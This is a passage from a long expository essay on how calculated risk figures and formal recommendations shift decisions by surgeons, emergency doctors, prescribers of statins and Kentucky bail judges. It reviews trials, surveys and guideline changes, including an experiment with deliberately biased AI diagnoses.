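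The urologists also chose which services they would order before an operation, such as a heart or lung assessment. These choices did differ between the groups in some cases. With several services and six cases, a few differences could arise by chance, but the finding makes sense because a surgeon who learns that a patient is at high risk can prepare the patient better instead of cancelling the operation. An experiment that records only whether surgeons would operate would miss that response.

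The same group then studied *gist*, a person's rough overall impression of a case, such as "this operation is dangerous". A surgeon can correct a percentage on a form without changing that impression. The group's follow-up, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, examines how the two formats affected urologists' impressions of surgery and its alternatives. Its title states the group's conclusion, which is close to the scale distortion account of anchoring.

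Surgeons' descriptions of their own work fit this account. *Use and Usefulness of Risk Prediction Tools in Urologic Surgery* reports a survey of 2,081 urologists, in which 30.4% routinely used risk prediction tools and 47.0% generally trusted their own assessment over a tool's estimate. Urologists with more years in practice used and trusted the tools less. In follow-up interviews, urologists said they relied on intuition and rough impressions, and used the tools to confirm a judgement or explain it to patients.

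Some emergency surgeons interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* described using the calculators when they already had a clear preference and wanted to convince the patient. One said that a surgeon could use them to "stack the deck against surgery". The figure may then affect the decision by influencing the patient, which an experiment with surgeons alone cannot detect.

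*The value of the "Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System" (SURPAS)*, a pilot study of real consultations before planned operations, found a similar difference. Among patients, 15.7% said that seeing their personal risks had affected the decision about surgery, compared with only 1.5% of the clinicians treating them. These percentages are self-reports rather than measured effects, and people may not notice what influences them. Many patients have also more or less decided before such a consultation. The surgeons in this study tended to expect lower risks than the tool gave, whereas Sacks's surgeons had expected higher ones, so a calculator will not always reassure. In April 2025 UNC Lineberger, a cancer centre in North Carolina, began a study that compares recorded consultations before and after urologists start using a visual display, including how strongly they recommend surgery.

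### Figures that changed the advice

Trials with chest-pain patients show that clinicians sometimes change their advice when they see a risk figure. In another experiment, neurosurgeons did so in one of two cases. Williamson, Ryser and colleagues (2020) reported that experiment in *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury*. They recruited 139 neurosurgeons at a conference and described two invented patients with severe head injuries and bleeding that pressed on the brain. About half of the neurosurgeons also saw figures from CRASH, a calculator that predicts outcomes after head injury. For one patient, aged 77, it gave a 65.6% risk of death within 14 days and a 93% risk of a poor outcome at six months, meaning death, a vegetative state or severe disability.

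Of the neurosurgeons who had seen these figures, 30% advised against surgery for this patient, compared with 13% of those who had not. The figures also lowered their estimates of the chance that the patient would be able to communicate and manage daily activities six months later. The median estimate was 30% without the figures and 20% with them. When the researchers adjusted for each neurosurgeon's estimate and background, the odds ratio for advising against surgery after seeing the figures fell from 2.8 to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with the figures working partly by lowering the estimates, but only 30 neurosurgeons had advised against surgery, too few to separate that effect from any other effect of the figures with any confidence.

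The second patient was 60 and had the same 93% risk of a poor outcome. The share of neurosurgeons advising against surgery was 37% without the figures and 45% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Even without the calculator, the neurosurgeons were more pessimistic about this patient than about the first, with a median estimate of 10% for the chance of recovery, so their estimates needed less correction.

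The two calculators also estimated different things. Sacks's surgeons saw the risk of the operation, and a low figure could also make waiting look safer. CRASH predicts how the patient will fare after the injury, and a bleak prediction means surgery is more likely to only prolong suffering. Even so, most of the neurosurgeons who saw the figures recommended an operation for both patients. In an earlier survey that Williamson and colleagues cite, neurosurgeons had said they would consider withholding aggressive treatment once the chance of certain poor outcomes reached 80%. Doctors may not apply the threshold they give in a survey when they decide on a particular case.

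Urologists were more willing to monitor a man's prostate cancer instead of treating it at once when they saw his chances of dying instead of his test results. Moser, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in the Appropriateness of Active Surveillance*, asked 57 urologists to rate how suitable five men with prostate cancer were for this approach, called active surveillance. The urologists rated each man twice without knowing it, once from his blood test and biopsy results and once from his chances of dying from prostate cancer and from anything else. Among urologists without specialist fellowship training, the median ratings for three of the men rose from 6, 5 and 5 out of 9 with the test results to 7, 8 and 8 with the probabilities. Those with fellowship training changed their ratings only slightly.

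In the other experiments, the doctors read the case and the figure together, so they could rely on their impression of the case. Moser's urologists had no biopsy result when they read the probabilities. Their ratings therefore show how they judged the same patients from probabilities alone, which a calculator doesn't usually show when a surgeon consults it with the patient's file open.

### Survival estimates for seriously ill patients

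Written cases don't show whether figures matter more in a hospital, where doctors can discuss them with colleagues and families. SUPPORT, an American trial in the 1990s, tested this with 4,804 patients in five teaching hospitals. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the results. The trial's aim was to spare dying patients prolonged and painful treatment that they did not want. In an earlier phase of the study, 38% of patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care, and fewer than half of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation.

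Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, likely outcome of resuscitation, and likely disability after two months. A specially trained nurse also spoke with patients, families and staff about prognosis and preferences. If the intervention had worked, it would have been hard to credit the estimates alone, since the nurse might have been responsible.

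The researchers found that the intervention improved none of their five target outcomes. Do-not-resuscitate orders were about as common as in the control group and came no earlier, and patients spent about as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. About 40% of patients in the intervention group discussed their wishes about resuscitation, compared with 37% in the control group.

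Poor delivery does not seem to explain this. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that 83% of the prognostic reports due on the third day reached the medical team on time. The nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with patients but only 3.5 with physicians, and felt fully involved in 81% of cases. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, reviewed explanations offered by critics, including that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses and that the information was badly presented. They judged each one inadequate and called for rethinking the assumptions behind the trial.

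The doctors may have had little to learn from the estimates. In a commentary for CancerNetwork, SUPPORT researchers contrast their experience with the common claim that doctors are far too optimistic about survival. They also note that adding doctors' own estimates made the SUPPORT model more accurate. If a doctor already expects a patient to die, a printed probability of death gives no new reason to change course. Good estimates should also shift care towards comfort for some patients and towards intensive treatment for others, and averages across thousands of patients could hide some of these changes. But these opposing shifts would not explain why doctors and patients hardly talked more about resuscitation.

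### Deliberately wrong AI scores

All these figures came from tools that their users had some reason to trust. Researchers can learn more about a figure's influence by making it wrong on purpose, because clinicians who shift their estimates towards it cannot be learning anything true about the patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases they also saw an AI model's predictions, some of which were systematically biased.

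Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explaining what the biased model had relied on did not reliably prevent the drop, and accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

The error in this experiment clearly affected the clinicians' diagnoses. A diagnosis is an estimate and not yet a choice of treatment, but the two are closely linked. Pneumonia calls for antibiotics and heart failure for drugs that remove fluid, so a doctor who accepts the wrong diagnosis will often give the wrong drug. Sacks's surgeons, by contrast, could revise a complication rate by 20 points and still have several other reasons to give the same advice.

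## Chest pain and heart-disease prevention

An emergency doctor whose patient has chest pain but reassuring first tests faces a simpler choice than surgeons, who often have to weigh one serious danger against another when deciding whether to operate. The patient will probably be fine, but a few such patients have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart that can be a heart attack or the warning of one. The doctor can accept that risk and send the patient home, or keep the patient for observation and more tests. Researchers and professional bodies have published figures for how many missed cases are acceptable, which the doctor can compare with a stated risk.

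### Computed probabilities in the emergency department

Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues (2009), in *Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients*, tested whether a computed probability would safely reduce testing and admissions. They analyzed 369 patients at a hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina, whose doctors had no definite plan to admit them. A program searched a database for earlier patients who matched each new patient on eight facts, such as age, sex and whether pressing on the chest reproduced the pain. The new patient's probability was the share of those earlier patients who had acute coronary syndrome. In one group, doctor and patient both received a printout with the percentage and a diagram, while the control group received no printout.

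Of the patients with a printout, 8.7% had a high-radiation scan that found nothing wrong, compared with 19.5% of the control group. The rate of needless admissions, in which the patient had no significant heart or circulation problem, was 5% with the printout and 11% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Doctors missed or delayed one diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome in the control group and none in the printout group. But only eight patients in the trial had the condition, far too few to establish that the printout was safe.

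Doctors ordered about as many tests overall with the printout as without it. Washington University's *Critical Review Form* (2018), an appraisal of the trial, reports 129 stress tests and similar investigations with the printout and 124 without it. Doctors with the printout ordered fewer tests that use radiation, 31 against 47, and the appraisal gives no clear reason for the switch. Choosing a different test does not mean accepting more risk of missing a heart attack, so the drop in radiation tests is poor evidence that the printout raised the level of risk doctors would accept.

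On average, the doctors had not overestimated the risk. Their own estimates, written down before anyone knew which group a patient would join, averaged 4%, the same as the program's. The printouts could still have changed their beliefs about particular patients. For example, a doctor who sends home anyone below 2% might put two patients at 4% each. If the printouts read 1% and 7%, the average is still 4%, but the doctor can now discharge one of them without changing the threshold. Alternatively, the doctor might accept a higher risk because having a reassuring number on paper feels like protection. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because the doctors gave their estimates only before seeing the printout.

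Kline's group then ran a larger trial at four centres, *Multicenter, randomized trial of quantitative pretest probability* (2014), with 550 patients who had chest pain and breathlessness. This time doctors received two probabilities, one for acute coronary syndrome and one for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), along with suggested actions designed to reduce radiation and cost. Among patients whose doctors received this information, 25% had a substantial dose of radiation to the chest and no significant diagnosis within 90 days, compared with 33% in the control group. The median cost of care was $934, compared with $1,275. Adverse events occurred in 11% of patients, compared with 16% in the control group, a difference that could be chance but gives no sign of harm.

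The doctors received the probabilities together with advice, so nobody can tell which changed their behaviour. Some may have followed the advice to avoid blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, without changing their view of the risk.

### Showing patients their own risk

*Shared decision making in patients with low risk chest pain* (Hess, Hollander and colleagues, 2016) tested showing the risk figure to patients. The trial included 898 patients in six American emergency departments, all of whom were being considered for admission to an observation unit for heart tests. Half received usual care. For the other half, a coordinator calculated the risk using a similar matching program and the result of the first blood test, and the clinician went through a one-page leaflet called Chest Pain Choice with the patient.

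A typical patient read that of every 100 people like them, 3 had a heart attack or "pre-heart attack" within 45 days and 97 did not. The coordinators rounded up, so a calculated 2.3% became 3 in 100. The patient could then choose to have a stress test during the visit, see a heart doctor within 24 to 72 hours, see their own doctor, or let the emergency doctor decide.

With the leaflet, 37.3% of patients went into the observation unit for testing, compared with 52.1% under usual care. An earlier single-hospital trial had found a reduction of 19 percentage points, according to *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of rapid chest-pain protocols. Some patients who went home took the test later. Within 30 days, 38.1% of the leaflet group and 45.6% of the usual-care group had taken a stress test, so the gap in testing was about half the gap in admissions.

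The researchers found no harm from the leaflet. One patient in the leaflet group had a heart attack after leaving hospital, but had chosen to be admitted and had a stress test that looked normal. The trial had a 78% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in major cardiac events. Since the patients' average calculated risk was under 4%, the trial could have missed even a doubling of harm.

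### Why more patients went home

Patients in the chest-pain trial had greatly overestimated their risk. After the visit, only 18.1% of those in usual care could state it to within 10% of the right value, compared with 65.0% of those who had seen the leaflet. The 10% must mean ten percentage points, because the rounding on the leaflets alone could exceed a tenth of the risk. Someone with a 3% risk can be wrong by more than ten points only by guessing too high, so unless many people left the question blank, most patients in usual care thought their risk was at least several times greater than it was. Correcting that belief would make more of them willing to leave, even if they tolerated no more risk than before.

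However, patients did not decide alone, and Hess and colleagues did not collect the clinicians' estimates. If these clinicians resembled the ones in Charlotte, their estimates were already about right. They may have admitted so many patients because they had low acceptance thresholds, which Hess and colleagues attribute to the medical, legal and psychological consequences of missing a case.

The leaflet could have raised those thresholds in several ways. Patients who help make a decision may be less likely to blame the doctor for it. Hess and colleagues cite a study in which patients were 19% more likely to blame their doctor for each extra point on a scale of uncertainty about the choice, and the leaflet lowered the average score by 2.9 points. Less blame reduces L in the threshold formula. A prompt appointment with a heart doctor also reduces L, but by protecting the patient. The leaflet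 also mentioned the cost, delay and radiation of testing, which makes going home more attractive and so increases G.

The patients' exaggerated fears are therefore well documented. Greater tolerance among the clinicians is plausible, but it was not measured. A leaflet with the same options but no risk figure would have helped to separate the two.

### The acceptable miss rate

Many emergency doctors say they would not send home a patient with a 3% risk, or even a much smaller one. At a 2018 conference, Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues asked clinicians what risk of a major adverse cardiac event (including death, heart attack and procedures to restore blood flow) within 30 days they would be comfortable with when discharging a patient. Of 509 respondents, 47% would accept no more than 1 in 1,000, and 29% would accept 1% to 2% (*Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients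 Home*, 2021). Doctors surveyed at two Boston academic hospitals tolerated more risk. Their answers ranged from 1% to 5%, and a narrow majority chose 1% to 2% (MDedge, *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*).

These answers imply very different views of how bad a missed event is compared with a needless admission. By the formula from the opening section, a doctor whose threshold is 2% treats a missed event as 49 times as bad, while a threshold of 1 in 1,000 makes it 999 times as bad. Admission has its own dangers, including infections, falls and unnecessary procedures. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 164 admitted patients suffers a preventable harm that contributes to their death. That estimate covers hospital patients generally, and healthier people admitted for a day of tests presumably face less danger, but it is still hard to reconcile with a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

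After the conference, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) published a policy on such patients. ACEP wrote that most patients and providers would accept a miss rate of 1% to 2% for major cardiac events within 30 days. One of the policy's formal recommendations concerns patients with low scores on HEART, a points tool based on history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood test. If these patients have normal results on two blood tests three hours apart, ACEP describes their risk as an "acceptable low rate".

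The published figure made little difference to what clinicians said they would accept. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues repeated the question at the same conference in 2021 (*What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, 2022). Half of the 126 respondents still accepted no more than 1 in 1,000, and 31% accepted 1% to 2%. The survey could have missed a modest shift, because the sample was small, included a lower share of Americans than the first, and represented only a small fraction of the 2,187 people who attended online. The researchers also suspect that the word "missed" made respondents think of poor practice and lawsuits. Missed heart attacks are the leading cause of malpractice claims, and a college's statement that a 1% miss rate is acceptable does not remove a doctor's fear of being sued over the one patient in 100 who is missed.

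Researchers have adopted the published figures more readily. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, the plan for a trial in Asian hospitals, cites a survey that put the acceptable rate below 1% and an analysis by Kline that put it at about 2%, given the harms of further testing. The plan allows the new method to produce up to 1.5 percentage points more events than usual care. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, reports that most emergency physicians consider a rate below 1% acceptable and that general practitioners would aim for 0.1% to 1.0%. About 1% has thus become a common standard for judging protocols, though many doctors want a stricter one.

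Whether doctors' discharge decisions meet a 1% limit also depends on which events are counted. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of the 926 patients whom doctors discharged under usual care had a major cardiac event. The study's definition included planned procedures and the discovery of a narrowed artery. Counting only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures reduces the rate to 0.5%.

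Doctors' survey answers are also stricter than their practice. In the Chest Pain Choice trial, about half of the patients in usual care were not admitted to the observation unit, although the average calculated risk was close to 4%. Doctors often repeat the blood test before discharge, and a normal result means the patient's risk is lower than first calculated, which explains some of the gap. But if doctors had applied a limit of 1 in 1,000, they would presumably have admitted far more of these patients.

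### How guidelines moved the cut-off for statins

In heart-disease prevention, committees choose and publish a risk cut-off, and sometimes change it, whereas emergency doctors mostly set their limits privately. The stated risk is the chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years, and the main decision is whether to prescribe a statin. Prescribing one is the cautious choice, so lowering the cut-off means accepting less risk without treatment.

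Until 2014, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended statin treatment from a risk of 20%. That February it proposed lowering the threshold to 10%, as Cardiovascular Business reported in *NICE backs lower-risk threshold for statin treatment*, and the new guideline followed in July. In 2023 NICE kept the 10% threshold but made statins an option below it. According to Pulse Today, the draft allowed doctors to consider a statin if the patient wanted one or if the score might be too low. The later entries in NICE's *Update information* list only minor changes in late 2025.

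NICE also estimated the benefit of treating people at lower risk. Of 1,000 people with a 5% risk, about 50 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If all 1,000 take a statin for that time, about 20 of them avoid one. The other 980 would have stayed well anyway or have a heart attack or stroke despite treatment. If statins prevent the same proportion of events at higher risks, about 40 people in 1,000 benefit at a 10% risk and about 80 at a 20% risk. Lowering the cut-off from 20% to 10% therefore meant accepting half as much expected benefit for people at the cut-off.

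The American change was more complicated because the formula and the cut-offs changed together. In March 2026, the *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, from the American Heart Association and other societies, replaced the 2018 guideline and switched from the pooled cohort equations to new ones called PREVENT. According to Guideline Central's summary of the guideline, *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), the new equations give estimates 40% to 50% lower for the same patient and are substantially better calibrated.

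Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, used national health survey data to estimate the effect on adults aged 30 to 79:

| Strength of recommendation | 2018 cut-off, old equations | 2026 cut-off, new equations | Change in adults taking or advised to take statins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (class 1) | 7.5% | 5% | 3.0 million fewer |
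| Including weaker (class 2) | 5% | 3%, or other new criteria | 20.8 million more |

Switching equations while keeping the 7.5% cut-off would have removed 10.4 million people from the stronger recommendation. Lowering the cut-off to 5% restored 7.4 million of them. The total includes 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79, whom the old risk cut-offs did not cover. Among adults aged 40 to 75, the number who qualified for the stronger recommendation fell by 5.3 million.

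Whether the new guideline tolerates less untreated risk depends on what the old 7.5% cut-off meant. If the committee had meant that doctors should leave any true risk below 7.5% untreated, better equations were a reason to treat fewer people, and a 5% cut-off tolerates less risk. But the old cut-off also identified a particular group of patients. Someone who scored 7.5% on the old equations typically scores about 4% on the new ones and no longer qualifies for the stronger recommendation. On the new scale, the cut-off rose from about 4% to 5%, so the committee now leaves slightly more risk untreated.

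Green and Chen could not determine why lower estimates of default did not lead to more loan approvals, whereas the American committee published the reasons for its cut-off. A 3% cut-off on the new equations selects about as many adults as 5% did on the old ones, and in trials statins did more good than harm once the event rate reached 3%. The new cut-off therefore keeps the number of people treated about the same, but the trial results would justify it even if that number changed. Readers can challenge either reason, which they could not do if thousands of doctors had gradually changed their habits instead.

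The adjustment changed which patients were taking or advised to take statins. Under the stronger recommendation, the share fell by about 4 percentage points among Black adults, compared with 1.5 points among white adults. Diao and colleagues attribute this to removing race from the equations, since the old ones had assigned Black adults a higher baseline risk. The share also fell by 4 points among men but rose slightly among women.

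The large increase in the table comes mainly from a new criterion, which lets doctors consider statins for adults aged 30 to 59 whose *30-year* risk is at least 10%, even if their ten-year risk is low. Sayed, Peterson and Navar estimated in August 2026 that 16 million adults meet this criterion despite a ten-year risk below 3%. Their study, summarized in ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), found that the share of untreated adults without heart disease who are eligible to consider a statin rose from 26% to 41%. A patient's stated risk is higher over 30 years than over ten, without any change in their health. The committee justifies using the longer period by arguing that damage to the arteries accumulates over decades, so starting treatment early may prevent more of it.

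### Whether doctors follow the cut-off

Being eligible for a drug doesn't mean a patient will be prescribed it. The 20 physicians interviewed for *From Calculation to Communication* (2024) mostly used risk calculators much as the urologists did, to improve or confirm their own judgement and to motivate patients. They mentioned the heart-disease calculator most often.

In the Stanford records analysed by Patel and colleagues, the prescribing threshold was about 24%, far above the American guideline's 7.5%, which suggests that doctors did not treat the guideline's cut-off as a rule. But that estimate comes from a smooth curve, which would hide a small jump in prescribing at 7.5%.

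Regression discontinuity could reveal such a jump. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact*, note that researchers have explored this design for statins, and they address the problem that clinics update both their formulas and their cut-offs. In one of their simulations, a prevention programme has room for only 30% of patients, so it raises its cut-off from 10% to about 18%. Patients with a 15% risk are then no longer referred, although nobody in the programme has come to think of that risk as less serious.

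An experiment with invented patients shows that doctors can readily change their prescriptions when a tool supplies the answer. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025) gave 102 Indonesian doctors nine cases each. The doctors had no tool for three cases, a conventional calculator for three, and what the researchers designed as an AI-based tool for three. With the AI-based tool, they put about 27 more patients per hundred into the correct risk category than without a tool. They also prescribed the appropriate statin more often, an improvement of 29%, and took about nine seconds less per case. Their aspirin prescriptions, blood-pressure prescriptions and referrals did not clearly improve.

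A general practitioner, not an AI model, wrote the AI-based tool's output, and consultant cardiologists reviewed it. It was meant to represent what a good machine-learning calculator might provide. The participating doctors did not know which of the two tools was meant to be the AI. The conventional calculator displayed a percentage, but the AI-based tool gave only a risk category and treatment advice. Doctors could have prescribed more statins because the category changed their view of the patient, or because the tool recommended a statin.

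## Kentucky bail: the same score with a new recommendation

The Indonesian doctors saw a risk category together with advice on what to do, and a change in Kentucky's bail law helps to separate the two. Kentucky judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the state began recommending what they should do about it. The method of calculating the risk stayed the same.

Bail is the set of conditions under which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. A judge who sets money bail requires a payment before release, and people who cannot pay stay in jail.

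### What judges heard before and after the law

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where the economist Alex Albright works. The version used from March 2011 to mid-2013 had twelve yes-or-no questions and was meant to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and added up the points for a total between 0 and 24. A pending case added 7 points, a previous misdemeanour conviction 2 and a previous felony conviction 1. Totals of 0 to 5 were "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high".

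The officer then phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the judge the points or a probability.

House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A man with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse would have 13 points, so the judge would now hear "moderate" and a recommendation against money bail. If he also had one felony conviction, he would have 14 points, and the judge would hear "high" and no recommendation. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

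About 90% of cases were in the lower two bands, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4. The legislature set the cut-off at 14, which the risk formula did not require, and so in effect asked judges to accept more risk.

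### Albright's two comparisons

Albright analyzed more than 130,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of people in jail, so she left those offences out.

She first uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, judges released 31% of the lower-risk group without money bail. The law raised that rate by 15 to 16 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

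Albright finds no sign that the two groups' trends were diverging before the law, but she has less than three months of data from that period, because Kentucky had changed the formula in March. The rise itself is more persuasive because it was abrupt and began when the law took effect, while the rate for high-risk defendants did not jump.

Her second comparison uses only defendants near the cut-off. After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above. The recommendation cannot explain all of that gap, because at 14 points the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rises from around 40% to 60%. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2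 percentage points for the recommendation. This is an increase of about 40%, since only 16% of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail.

### Judges who had ignored the label

The law also made it compulsory for judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had never asked for it, part of the 6.2 points could come from hearing the label for the first time. Albright estimated how many had used it from the boundary between "low" and "moderate", where the label changes but the recommendation does not:

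| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | What changes at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | The label |
| Moderate to high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | The label, the share with felony convictions and, after the law, the recommendation |

If every judge used the label after the law, and all judges respond to it alike, judges were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law. In the other 20%, judges first heard the label after the law.

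These new users could have contributed at most 1.6 points. This assumes that the label caused the whole 6.5-point gap at the upper boundary before the law. Since the label was used in 80% of cases, its effect where used would be 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, and extending it to the remaining 20% would add 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is Albright's estimate of a 30–40% increase for defendants near the cut-off.

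The lower end of this range depends heavily on the 80% figure. If judges had used the label in only half of cases, the same calculation would give an effect of 13 points in the cases where they used it. Extending the label's use to the other half would add 6.5 points, enough to explain the entire 6.2. The 80% figure comes from a gap measured on less than three months of data, and the range of 4.6 to 6.2 does not include the resulting uncertainty.

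Albright's other check, which does not need the figure, looks at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. The judge could tell from the phone call that these people were low risk, so the label added almost no information. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and the law raised this by about 15 percentage points. This is the best evidence in the study that the recommendation itself changed decisions, although it still relies on high-risk defendants, a very different group, to estimate what would have happened without the law.

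The 50% figure covers everyone with a low or moderate score, while the 30–40% figure covers defendants near the cut-off, for whom the uncorrected increase was about 40%.

### How advice could raise the acceptance threshold

Albright explains the result with a model in which judges care about criticism. A released defendant who commits a crime makes the judge look careless. If the judge sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have offended, so the judge can't be proved right. The judge compares two expected costs:

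- releasing without money bail costs the chance of misconduct × the blame for misconduct;
- setting money bail costs the chance that the defendant stays in jail × the cost to the judge of having jailed someone.

Suppose half of defendants given money bail stay in jail, and the judge assigns a penalty of 1 to each detention and 5 to misconduct after release. The average penalty is then 0.5 for money bail and 5 times the chance of misconduct for release, so the judge will release anyone whose risk is below 10%. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, and this halves the penalty for misconduct to 2.5, the threshold doubles to 20%.

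Albright contrasts this with a theory in which a recommendation affects decisions only by giving judges information about risk. Under that theory, judges who already know the risk level would learn nothing from the recommendation, so their decisions should not change. If the recommendation instead reduces blame, releases should rise for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stay the same for high-risk ones, which is roughly what happened.

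By contrast, the penalty described by McLaughlin and Spiess applies only to mistakes made against advice. In Kentucky the advice was to release, so a judge who ignored it and set money bail would be penalized only for jailing someone harmless. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that such a mistake rarely attracts scrutiny because nobody sees it. On their account, then, blame gives judges more reason to follow advice to detain than advice to release.

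Their model can still explain Kentucky if the penalty comes from feeling losses more keenly than gains, rather than from blame. If judges treat the recommended action as the normal one, they will count the harm of a needless detention as a loss. The judge in the opening section gains 1 from a harmless release and loses 19 from a harmful one. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a recommendation to release raises that judge's threshold from 5% to 2/(2 + 19), or 9.5%. Alternatively, any override might carry a small fixed penalty, even when it turns out well. A fixed penalty of 1 would raise the same judge's threshold to (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. Having to give the officer a reason is a slight penalty of this kind.

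McLaughlin and Spiess mostly regard this influence as harmful, because a judge who relies too heavily on the advice will ignore relevant information that the formula lacks. They prove that giving a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none. They propose giving the more distorting recommendation less often, or giving none when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain.

But they make an exception when a tool's designer and its user disagree about how serious different mistakes are. The designer may then get decisions it considers better because people give the advice too much weight. Kentucky's legislature plainly disagreed with its judges. If judges had been jailing people mainly to protect themselves, their threshold for jailing someone was lower than the public interest required, and sharing the blame moved it in the right direction. If their caution had reflected real danger,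 sharing the blame exposed the public to more risk than was justified.

### What the decisions cannot show about motive

The Kentucky records contain bail decisions, but not what the judges believed or feared. Several motives other than blame would produce the same pattern.

The recommendation may have changed judges' estimates of risk. Albright's model assumes that judges learned nothing about risk from it beyond the label, but the label only ranked defendants. If a judge had taken "moderate" to mean a 40% chance of misconduct and then learned that the state wanted such people released, the judge might reasonably think the true figure was lower. Perceived risk would then have changed while the judge's threshold stayed the same. This explanation is less natural for people with no risk factors, whom judges presumably already thought safe.

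Judges may also have followed the legislature's recommendation out of respect for the law, even though it left them a choice. Or some may have concluded from the law that jailing people before trial does more harm than they had thought. In the threshold formula, that belief raises G, whereas less blame lowers L, and the bail records can't be used to tell these effects apart.

Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. According to a news report that she cites, judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed people, and the district attorney faced calls for removal over the bail, which did not fit the risk assessment. The New York judges were bound by law, which gave them a better excuse than advice that a judge could override in two words.

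*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The obvious explanation is concern about public reaction, since an approaching election does not make a defendant more dangerous. The finding shows that scrutiny can make judges follow advice to detain, but it does not establish that advice to release defendants shielded Kentucky judges from public reaction.

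### The rise in releases faded

Albright's data end in June 2013. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, tracked the reform over a longer period in an earlier study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without posting money rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

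The effect on who stayed in jail was small. A policy brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) estimates that full compliance with the recommendations would have raised the release rate of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The actual rise was 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

Part of the shortfall arose because judges overrode the recommendation. Adding Albright's increase of 15 to 16 percentage points to the earlier rate of 31% suggests judges still set money bail for about half of the people they were advised to release without it. Many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would also presumably have paid and gone home anyway. A judge who drops a $100 bail the defendant could easily afford has followed the recommendation while accepting little extra risk. The increase in release without money bail therefore overstates how much additional risk judges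 accepted.

Kentucky judges heard "low" or "moderate" thousands of times together with advice to release, and they became less willing to follow that advice, which is the opposite of normalization. Virginia's judges also came to use their sentencing scores less over time. In some experiments with repeated choices, however, people become less cautious.

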